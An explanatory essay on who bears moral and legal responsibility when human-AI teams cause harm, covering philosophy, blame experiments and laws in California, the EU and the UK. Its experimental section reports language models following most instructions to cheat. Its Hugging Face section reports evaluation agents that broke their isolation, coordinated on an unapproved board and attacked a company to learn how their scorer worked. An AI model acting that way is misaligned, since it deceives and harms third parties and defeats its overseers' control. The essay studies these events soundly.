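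Kiener thinks that if the lorry drives itself, many people may be in the driver's position. Software engineers wrote the code, a team tested it, compliance officers checked it against safety standards, designers decided which warnings the user would see, and the user relied on it. The problem is then how to deal with so many answerable people. Kiener's conditions are narrower than Floridi's default, which starts by holding everyone in the network fully responsible. A past borrower whose records helped to train the lending model had no obligation to guard against discrimination. The case of a tester who skipped a test is less clear, because people disagree about whether failing to act can cause harm.

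Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of cases like the lorry driver's, but admits that his argument isn't conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable at all, because the accident didn't reflect any judgment of his. Even if Kiener is right, the gap that worried Matthias remains. Kiener says that people can avoid blame by showing that they took due care, so a dozen people could be answerable for a harm without any of them being blameworthy. His view would still help the applicants, because they could demand explanations from people who might otherwise have referred them to someone else.

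Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces to the old problems of many hands and collective agency. That fits much of the lending case, where engineers, managers and officers each did a little. But Storrs-Fox has found at least one difference. Every decision in an all-human bank involves a person with moral understanding, however small her part, whereas a decision in a mixed bank may involve no such person.

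### Which arguments depend on today's systems

Several claims that AI lacks moral grasp are explicitly limited to particular systems at a particular time. Storrs-Fox limits his to current and near-future AI. Erskine's examples in May 2024 were an armed robotic sentry tested on the Korean border and language models such as ChatGPT, and she said that people should reassess the matter as the technology develops. AI systems have become much more capable since then. That doesn't show that they have moral grasp, since a system can become better at detecting fraud without understanding what is wrong with fraud. But a judgment about the systems of 2024 is weak evidence about a system that a bank installs now.

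Other arguments would survive even if engineers built a system with undoubted moral grasp.

| Argument | What would change if an AI system had moral grasp? |
|---|---|
| Matthias: learning machines create responsibility gaps | The system might be able to take the blame, which would close some gaps. |
| Storrs-Fox: humans must have a suitable role in a mixed group's act | AI members could supply the group's moral grasp, so humans might not be needed. |
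| Erskine: treating machines as moral agents misplaces responsibility | This might no longer be a mistake about that system, but people could still make it about others. |
| Hakli and Mäkelä: engineered values undermine responsibility | Nothing, because they already grant the robot every capacity. |
| Altehenger and Menges: there is some reason to blame AI systems | Nothing essential, because they don't assume that the systems are blameworthy. |
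| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks: there are no responsibility gaps | There would still be none, but the system could be to blame. |
| Kiener: many people are answerable | The same people would still be answerable, and the system might join them. |

List doesn't claim that AI will always lack moral grasp. He says what a system would need to qualify and leaves it to engineers to try to build one. Whether they succeed matters most for Storrs-Fox's argument. If a model could supply a bank's moral grasp, the bank could remove the officer and still be culpable for its lending. A bank that wanted to avoid paying her salary would then have a reason to claim that its model understands fairness, and outsiders would have a reason to ask for better evidence than the model's self-descriptions.

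## What experiments show about blame and conduct in human-AI teams

The bank's customers will blame somebody for the rejections as soon as the story breaks, even if philosophers still disagree about who deserves it. An officer who expects the blame may work differently because of it. Researchers have run experiments on how people blame human-AI teams and on how people and AI systems behave when they share a task.

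### Blame for a person with an AI partner

Nyilasy and colleagues ran four experiments on two-member lending teams. Some participants read about a person working with an AI system, and others about two people. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, but nothing in the story showed which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a 100-point slider.

| Participants | Mistake | Whose responsibility | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
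|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discrimination | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 602 | Falsified financial information | An employee's | 64.6 or 65.6 (the paper gives both) | 51.4 |
| | Wrong file numbers | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 296 | Loans too large to repay | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 601 | Discrimination | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| | Discrimination | An employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Participants gave the person between 7 and 14 points more blame when the partner was an AI than when it was a human. They blamed themselves less than they blamed another employee, but the increase was about the same in both cases. It was also about the same for a filing error as for falsified finances.

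People didn't always blame the human more than the machine. In the experiment with 302 participants, those with an AI partner put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. Their answers also varied more than those of people with a human partner, so the average probably combines some who blamed themselves heavily with others who blamed the machine.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the difference by perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits set by others, so the human partner looks like the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision. In the experiment with 602 participants, people also used a slider to rate which partner had more autonomy. The person scored about 70 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average difference of 12.2, or less than half.

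Even that figure should be read cautiously, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Someone who had just blamed the employee might have justified it by rating her as free to act. A better test would vary the AI system's autonomy and measure whether blame changes with it.

Participants also saw less of a mind in the AI partner, but this didn't predict how they divided responsibility. One of the four questions about mind was whether the partner could tell right from wrong, which is close to what philosophers mean by moral grasp. So moral grasp, which matters most in Storrs-Fox's argument, seems to have had little influence on these participants.

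Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. This gives researchers more freedom to choose an analysis that supports their hypothesis. The effect appeared in all six comparisons, and the data are public, but all six concern an imaginary bank.

### A German study that seems to show the opposite

In a preregistered study, *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) reached a conclusion that looks incompatible with this one. They asked 1,653 people in Germany about Maria, a patient whose physician checks a breast image for a tumour. Either a colleague or an AI system advises the physician, who follows or rejects the advice, and the diagnosis turns out to be right or wrong. Respondents rated the moral responsibility of everyone involved on separate scales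 from 0 to 6.

After a wrong diagnosis, the responsibility ratings for all the humans totaled 15.77 when the adviser was a colleague and 13.70 when it was an AI system. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people attribute less responsibility to humans in mixed teams. But the ratings for each party, averaged over right and wrong diagnoses, complicate this conclusion.

| | Adviser is a colleague | Adviser is an AI system |
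|---|---|---|
| Treating physician | 5.02 | 5.22 |
| Adviser | 3.49 | 1.78 |
| Hospital management | 2.70 | 3.10 |
| Colleague's instructors or AI system's developers | 1.86 | 2.63 |

The treating physician, who corresponds most closely to the loan officer, and the hospital's managers both received slightly *more* responsibility with an AI adviser. The human total still fell, because the AI replaced a colleague who had received 3.49 points and the increases for the others didn't make up for that. With the AI system's rating included, the two totals after a wrong diagnosis were almost identical.

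Dividing the physician's rating by the combined total for her and her adviser gives a figure roughly comparable to a slider answer. She receives 5.02 of 8.51 points (59%) with a human adviser and 5.22 of 7.00 (75%) with an AI adviser. The German respondents therefore gave the human adviser a share 16 percentage points larger than the AI's, a slightly bigger difference than in the lending experiments. The conversion is crude, because these respondents were not dividing a fixed amount, but it suggests that the two studies differ more in how they total responsibility than in how their participants judged it.

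When a slider divides blame between the officer and the AI system, a higher score for the officer could mean that people blame her more, or only that they blame the system less than they would have blamed a colleague. In the German study, the adviser's rating changed much more than the physician's.

Krügel and colleagues found that respondents who thought machines might one day become conscious attributed more responsibility to the AI adviser. Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived mind made no difference on the lending teams. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Krügel and colleagues asked what machines in general might become, while Nyilasy and colleagues asked about the particular partner in the story.

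### Whether the AI acted, and what it chose

Neither study shows how people would judge someone who worked alone. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) came closer by comparing drivers whose AI warning system was either active or inactive. Its 746 participants rated the driver and the system separately on 200-point scales. When the car crashed, they rated the driver 28 points lower and the system 47 points higher if the system had been active. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the driver 43 points lower and the system 137 points higher if the system had been active, which gave the two about equal credit.

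Participants' judgments of the AI system's responsibility didn't depend on whether it spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. In a follow-up with 194 people, participants didn't hold a warning system without AI more responsible when it was active. Yet they saw the AI system as a tool too, which evidently didn't stop them from holding it responsible.

A warning system has little freedom to choose. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much freedom an AI system had in stories where it made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much the AI and the user were to blame on separate 100-point scales.

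| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Once the AI system chose the criminal method, it received more blame than the user. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. This supports the idea that blame follows perceived autonomy, but the experiment didn't isolate autonomy, because the user's request changed too. A user who orders a hack is more clearly guilty than one who asks for money and may only be naive.

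Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles. When an AI system told a person to hack accounts and the person obeyed, participants gave the person about 87 points of blame and the AI 57. Humans got about 87 points whether they gave the criminal order or carried it out, and AI systems got far less in either role. Participants may have thought a person can refuse an order more easily than a machine, or that ordering a crime is worse when a person does it.

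Adding other parties to the story also changed how people judged the user. When Carro and Lagnado introduced a developer who had skipped safety tests, ratings of the user fell while ratings of the AI system stayed much the same. When they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. They compared groups recruited in separate rounds, so part of this drop may reflect differences between the participants. If the effect is real, a vendor could make a bank's managers look less guilty by describing its product as a chain of modules.

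### When both partners make a mistake

The lending experiments left open who had erred. Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame?*, 2025) instead told participants whether each agent had broken a norm. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm, and this held equally for humans and machines. In the last study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

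A larger study of driving found a difference where Meier and colleagues did not. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people judged accidents in which a human and an intelligent car shared the driving and both made mistakes. They blamed the human more. People may think a human who shares control of a car should have caught the machine's mistake, whereas a machine acting independently has nobody to do so. But none of these studies varied supervision separately, so this is only a guess.

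*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, describes two experiments that varied human supervision of an AI system. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. In one version a nurse is "in the loop", meaning that she has to authorise every decision. In another she is "on the loop", meaning that she intervenes only when necessary. In a third she is "out of the loop", because people gave up control once the system was running.

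In the experiment with 260 participants, people blamed the nurse a very similar amount whether she authorised decisions or only monitored them, but very differently when she was out of the loop. Their blame for the AI system was effectively the same in all three versions. If people judge bank staff in the same way, a loan officer who moves from approving each file to monitoring a stream of decisions will be blamed about as much as before, although she is less likely to notice any particular mistake.

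The other experiment, with 520 participants, varied the quality of the system's design. A well-designed system responded to the reasons the people involved would consider decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When the design was worse, participants blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, but they didn't blame the nurse any less. One would expect this from Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

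### What could explain the conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes any simple statement that AI raises or lowers human responsibility unreliable.

| Study | Roles | What participants knew about the mistake | Main comparison | Response scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Partners who process loans | The team erred, but not which member | AI partner or human partner | One slider for both partners |
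| Krügel and colleagues | An adviser and a physician who decides | Whether the advice was right and the physician followed it | AI adviser or human adviser | Separate ratings for six parties |
| Longin and colleagues | A driver and a warning system | Whether the car crashed | Active or inactive AI system | Separate ratings for the two |
| Carro and Lagnado | A user and an AI system that acts for the user | Who chose the goal and the method | How much the AI chose | Separate ratings for each party |

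People may blame someone with an AI partner less than someone acting alone, but more than someone with a human partner. That would explain much of the disagreement. Participants would shift some responsibility from the driver to an active warning system, but hold the loan officer more responsible when she works with a model than with a colleague. Evidence about who chose the harmful step can outweigh this tendency, as it did when the AI decided to hack. Without such evidence, participants probably assume the human was in charge.

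This account fits most of the results, but nobody has tested it as a whole. That would take a single experiment that compared working alone, with a colleague and with an AI system, and let participants rate each party separately, including the vendor and the managers. The slider let participants divide blame only between the officer and her partner, whereas the German respondents held developers and hospital managers substantially responsible.

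People might also blame the bank itself. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people that a worker, a company or a robot had used a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Participants thought the act about equally wrong whoever did it, and cared much more about whether the agent had known of the side effects. But as Carro and Lagnado report, they blamed the robot less than the worker or the company. Ordinary people seem willing to blame a company, as List and Pettit do, though the experiment doesn't show whether they meant the company itself or the people running it.

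### From who gets blamed to who deserves it

None of this shows that the loan officer deserves more blame when she works with a model. The participants' answers show whom people suspect when they know very little. Participants weren't told what she had checked or could have known, so they couldn't have detected any negligence.

Nyilasy and colleagues think that participants should have divided responsibility equally, since the story gave no reason to favour either partner. But an equal split assumes that an AI system can bear half of the responsibility, which many philosophers deny. A participant who agrees with them might move the slider all the way to the human, or refuse to use it because the human may have done nothing wrong either.

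Experiments can still settle some questions that philosophers raise. For example, Da Silva's account of responsibility gaps depends partly on how people feel, which researchers can measure. The German respondents assigned some responsibility to the AI adviser, so they may not have felt that any was missing. A survey cannot show whether the adviser could really bear that responsibility.

People's judgments about blame also have consequences, whether or not they are right. Krügel and colleagues worry that physicians may tolerate more wrong diagnoses if some of the responsibility shifts to a machine. A bank that knows its officers are likely to be blamed has a reason to keep good records of what the model recommended, when an officer objected and who had the authority to change the process. Those records would also help an investigator determine whether an officer was at fault.

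### Sharing a task, and cheating through a machine

People may do less when others could act instead, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students heard someone over an intercom who seemed to be having a seizure. The more people they thought were also listening, the less likely they were to go for help.

An AI partner might weaken someone's sense of duty in the same way. Participants who imagined working on a lending team claimed more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one, which is some indirect evidence against this. But they were thinking about a mistake that had already happened, in a job they didn't have, and someone who reports feeling responsible in a questionnaire may still approve forty files without reading them.

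Experiments with real money give better evidence about conduct. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments using a standard test of honesty, in which participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. They all saw the same rolls, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, while others had to instruct a machine to do it.

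| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The 597 participants in this study had no choice about delegating. In another study, 801 people faced the same four arrangements, but those with a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

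Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating more comfortable. Turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the details to the machine, whereas someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't easily deny what she is doing. Even people who wrote explicit rules cheated more than those who reported the rolls themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of these categories, so the layout of the dial can't fully explain them.

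A bank manager might similarly balk at a written rule to reject everyone from a particular district, yet request a model that "minimises defaults" without asking how. The experiment was about small lies about dice, and discrimination may work differently. But if the comparison holds, her ignorance may be part of what made the instruction attractive, which would make it a poor excuse.

### Who refuses a dishonest order

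Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write ordinary-language instructions for human and machine agents. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat on the die rolls more often than they asked humans.

The human and AI agents behaved very differently, though. The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax task, in which participants declared earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models followed about 95% of such instructions for the die rolls and about 60% for the tax task.

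Those models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for newer models. Reminders about honesty reduced cheating, but a general appeal to fairness reduced it much less than a blunt ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. A bank would find it hard to rely on such specific bans because it would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing and ban it separately.

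Refusal matters because it gives a team a chance to stop. A manager who wants a dishonest result has to find a human officer who will go along with it, and the officer might complain to someone else. With a compliant model, the manager's own conscience may be the only check left. This gives the bank a practical reason to keep people in the process, whether or not one accepts Storrs-Fox's argument that their presence can make the bank culpable.

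Krügel and colleagues cite *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) as evidence that people may also be able to deflect punishment by delegating to machines. Participants in this laboratory experiment could delegate a logic task to another person or to an algorithm. The researchers set the algorithm to perform as well as the people in the room, so that nobody would choose or avoid it because of its skill.

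But delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Choosing a strategy in advance might protect people from the temptation to hold back later. The die-roll task had no shared loss to avert, and participants earned more for every extra point. Whether a machine encourages bad conduct therefore depends partly on what its users stand to gain and how they instruct it.

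### Well-behaved members in a badly behaved group

The die-roll results cast doubt on the idea that a team will behave well if its members do. Almost everyone was honest when reporting personally, and the machine followed its settings, yet together they often cheated. An individualist can fairly reply that the person who turned the dial behaved badly. But a bank that had tested only how she behaved on her own would not have predicted the cheating.

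Groups of only AI systems raise the same problem without a human to blame. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six language models. Each model answered alone, and then copies of it discussed the dilemmas in pairs or groups of three. After six rounds, each copy privately rated how acceptable the proposed action was, from 1 to 7.

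In "personal" dilemmas, which involved direct harm such as pushing one person to his death to save five, the groups accepted the harm more readily than the lone models did. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 (a log-odds estimate of 0.594). It produced no significant change in "impersonal" dilemmas, where someone might flip a switch that kills one person and saves several. All six models shifted on the personal dilemmas, but GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

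Human groups shift in a similar direction, apparently because discussion makes them more sensitive to consequences. The reason for the models' shift is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues say that, overall, the groups became more impartial between people. But in their separate results, no model became significantly more impartial, while five of the six became more willing to accept direct harm as a means to a good end.

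The groups may have changed their ratings because they deliberated for longer, rather than because they had several members. They had six rounds to reconsider, while a lone model gave its judgment without discussion. A single model that argued with itself for six rounds might have changed its ratings too. Even then, anyone who relied on the model's first answer would still be surprised by the group's decision.

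A shift towards accepting harm for the greater good is also not obviously a moral decline, since a utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall consequences, might consider it an improvement. The experiment does show that testing a model alone may not predict what several copies of it will conclude together. If the bank replaced its loan committee with three copies of a model, it would need to test the committee's decisions as well as the single model's, including how often the copies talk each other out of a sound objection.

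## How laws and investigations have assigned responsibility

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. But the airline gave the discount only to people who asked before they flew. When Moffatt complained, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for Californian legislators, recounts the case.

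A court judges a group from outside and has to name a responsible party. Moffatt couldn't recover money from a chatbot or from the airline's practices, so he claimed against the airline itself, which the law recognised as a defendant. This gave him a remedy without anyone having to find the employee who set up the chatbot, but it established very little about whether that employee had done anything wrong. Legal liability settles who must pay, put something right or accept a penalty. It sometimes depends on fault, but a liable company may deserve no moral blame, and people who deserve blame may never appear in court.

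### California: no blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out arguments like Air Canada's. In civil cases, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it became part of the state's Civil Code in January 2026. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) lists it as section 1714.46.

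The law removes a defence that, as far as the Senate committee knew, no defendant had used successfully. It does not give victims a new reason to sue. An applicant who accuses the bank of negligence still has to show that it owed her a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused her loss.

TechNet, a technology industry group, feared that a California bill would make companies liable for any harm involving AI, however careful they had been, and stop them from arguing about what they could have foreseen. According to a later California Legislature analysis, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it allows. The final text lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and show that other people or companies were also at fault.

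Suppose that a rejected applicant sues both the bank and the vendor. Under the law, neither can defend itself by saying that the model rejected the applicant on its own. But the vendor can still argue that its model only recommended outcomes, because that is a claim about what the officer did, not about the model's autonomy. The bank can argue that the vendor never tested the model properly, and both can still blame the officer.

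Courts will also have to distinguish forbidden arguments from permitted ones. Defendants cannot argue that the model acted by itself, but they might be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), written before the amendment, reports that legislators expected defendants to argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, and wanted to prevent this. The amended text seems to allow much of that argument. If a court accepts it and finds that everyone was careful, the applicant may get nothing, and the responsibility gap will remain.

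Discrimination claims that require proof of intent raise a further difficulty. The Assembly committee asks how they can apply when an AI system causes the harm. In earlier cases, claimants pointed to people's actions, such as designing a tool to sort users in a discriminatory way. Nobody on the lending team seems to have intended to discriminate.

### The European Union: liability without fault

Under the EU's revised product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable even if it wasn't careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out what member states' national laws must provide. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December. Software counts as a product, and the developer of an AI system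 counts as a manufacturer.

Under the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer must pay compensation if a defect in its product harms someone. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council justify liability without fault as a way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. Such liability resembles Floridi's faultless responsibility, except that it implies nothing about anyone's morals.

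The directive would do little for the rejected applicants, who would have to rely on other laws. It covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves.

Suppose that Maria, the patient in the German study of AI-supported medicine, has a tumour, but a new AI system reports to her physician that she doesn't. If her cancer gets worse because of a defect in the system, the developer would have to compensate her. One missed tumour wouldn't prove a defect, since no method finds every tumour. But Maria could ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refused, the court would presume that the system was defective. The court would also presume a defect if the technology made one excessively hard to prove and Maria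 had shown that there probably was one. The developer could try to rebut the presumption.

The developer couldn't reduce what it owed Maria by showing that her physician had also been careless. If several companies were liable, she could claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. Compensating her under the directive therefore doesn't require a responsibility score for each party. The directive barely addresses the physician, whose liability for a careless diagnosis depends on national law.

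The directive also covers the learning machines that worried Matthias. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software still under their control. They count as being in control as long as they can supply updates.

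They still excuse a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Maria could then be left without compensation. The directive allows member states to set up schemes that pay victims when no company can be held liable, or when the liable company is insolvent. Unlike a court case, such a scheme could pay Maria without a defendant.

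### The United Kingdom: deciding in advance who answers

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Every authorised self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", in practice a company, which takes general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the government can order the company to take steps to prevent similar infractions without first showing that it was careless.

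Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who sits in a self-driving vehicle ready to drive, but isn't controlling it, is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. She must still be fit and qualified to drive. The vehicle may signal her to take over, but it must give her enough time to prepare, and her protection normally lasts until that time runs out. She loses this protection if she deliberately tampers with the equipment to use the self-driving feature where it isn't authorised. These rules did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and the official text still marked them as prospective that August.

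A rule like the Act's, which doesn't cover loans, could help the loan officer. A regulator would name one company to answer for the model, and the officer would be safe from blame for the model's decisions until the system handed a decision over to her and gave her time to read the file. Giving her forty files before lunch wouldn't meet that standard. The rule would make her much less likely to end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. Her protection would be weaker if the bank required her to approve every recommendation, because she would then arguably be making the decisions herself, as a driver does.

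The Act can also hold individuals inside the company liable. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false information about safety or withholds information it has to provide. The person the company nominated as responsible for that information also commits the offence, unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager commits it if he consented to it or connived in it. Their positions differ morally because the manager knew what was happening, while the nominee might be an honest person who can't produce the records that would clear her.

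| Rule | Who answers | On what ground | How the lending team would fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, if the claimant proves her case | Existing civil law, such as negligence | The bank and vendor could blame each other or the officer, but not the model's autonomy |
| EU directive | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or distributor | A defective product injured someone or damaged property or data | The applicants would have no claim for discrimination or financial loss alone |
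| UK Act | The authorised company, and the person in the vehicle for some matters | The role each has, and who was in control | The Act doesn't apply, but a similar rule would protect the officer while the model decided |

The Act separates explaining an accident from deciding who is liable for it. Its inspectors investigate what caused an incident but may not determine blame. They can report facts from which readers might infer blame, as long as they give no opinion on it. This gives the system approach to accidents a legal basis. An inspector can say that a warning light was easy to miss without deciding whether its designer was negligent.

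### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

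METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. METR thought they had attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A test of a single agent could easily have missed this kind of cooperation.

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and then changed its practices. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause is not an admission of legal fault, because a company can pause training as a precaution.

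Public authorities have directed their inquiries at OpenAI as a company. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI and other AI developers, but that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. Opening an inquiry doesn't establish that anyone was at fault.

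These accounts can all be right. The company that ran the agents could still be responsible even if METR correctly explained what they were trying to do, though a ruling against the company wouldn't explain why 700 agents joined in. The agents could also have had a goal without understanding right and wrong. A critic who wanted to blame particular people would need to know who designed the isolation, who was watching the agents, and what those people had reason to expect.

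If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, AB 316 would bar OpenAI from arguing in its defense that its agents had acted autonomously. Hugging Face would still have to prove its case, and OpenAI could argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The EU directive wouldn't help Hugging Face even after December, because only individuals can claim compensation under it.

### One legal entity for many agents

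OpenAI ran all 1,200 agents, so a court wouldn't need to work out which agent did what before naming a defendant. Other collectives may have no obvious owner. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that AI agents with different skills could form group agents, much as people form corporations, and do things that none could do alone. They warn that the problem of many hands makes it difficult to track accountability in large systems of agents.

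A company is one legal person, however many people work for it, so a customer can sue it without identifying the employee who made the mistake. A legislature could similarly make one legal entity liable for everything a collective of agents does. Victims would then have someone to sue even if the harm arose from thousands of messages, none of them decisive.

That entity could be an existing company that accepts the role, like the authorised company behind a self-driving vehicle. This would be a modest change, because such a company already has assets, managers and a reputation to lose. A more radical option is to make the collective itself a legal person, but the people who profit from it could then leave it with no money and let it take the blame. The Senate committee cites the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against ideas that might let the people and companies behind AI systems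 avoid liability in this way. Limited liability adds to this concern, since a company's shareholders normally lose only what they invested.

A legislature could reduce the danger by requiring the entity to hold insurance or prove sound finances, as the UK Act does. The legislature could also hold the owners liable if they set up the entity to avoid paying. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, written in response to reports of agents escaping their containment, describes how the law might treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals. Treating them as minors would leave somebody else, like a parent, with some of the responsibility.

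None of these arrangements would show that the collective was morally responsible. List and Pettit require a group agent to understand its options well enough to judge right from wrong, which a registry office does not check when it accepts a completed form. A legislature could have good reasons to make a collective liable long before anyone could sensibly blame it, or could decide never to make it liable even if it met List and Pettit's conditions.

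### When agents belong to different organisations

An entity can answer for a collective only if people can tell which agents belong to the collective. Tomašev and colleagues describe a team of four agents that produces a financial report. One coordinates the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures, and the fourth analyses the trends. Suppose each agent belongs to a different company, and a bank refuses a loan to a sound business because one agent misread the business's income. The four agents may have worked together for only a few seconds, and may never do so again.

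*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* proposes tracing responsibility through such chains with the Downstream Principle, which holds that an agent that can refuse what others offer it is responsible for what it accepts. The coordinating agent didn't have to trust the figures, so it is responsible for relying on them, and its owner has ultimate responsibility. The bank is responsible for choosing to use the service at all. Terms and conditions also usually transfer responsibility for safe use to the customer.

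This principle gives courts a clear place to start and encourages users to check what they receive. But a user who is free to refuse a figure may not be able to tell that it is wrong. The principle would also tend to move responsibility towards the loan officer at the end of the chain. The EU directive instead starts with the manufacturer, and it doesn't allow a contract to limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person.

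How far anyone can trace a failure also depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a platform with common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A bank that runs all its own agents can keep a complete record of what they do. On a shared platform, the bank depends on other companies to keep records and hand them over. On the open internet, it may not know whose agent it is dealing with.

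Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents and be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. They say that standards for identifying agents still need work. Without such standards, a victim may know that her systems were attacked but not whom to sue. Even though OpenAI was looking, it identified its own agents as the likely source only four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

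The EU directive deals with a simpler version of this problem. If an injured person can't find a manufacturer or importer in the EU, she can ask the distributor to identify one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. Some online platforms face the same rule. A legislature could extend it to platforms where AI agents trade with one another, so that a platform would have to name an agent's owner or pay for the harm. This would give platforms a strong reason to check who was using them. The rule would not help someone harmed by agents that met on the open internet, where there may be no platform to ask.
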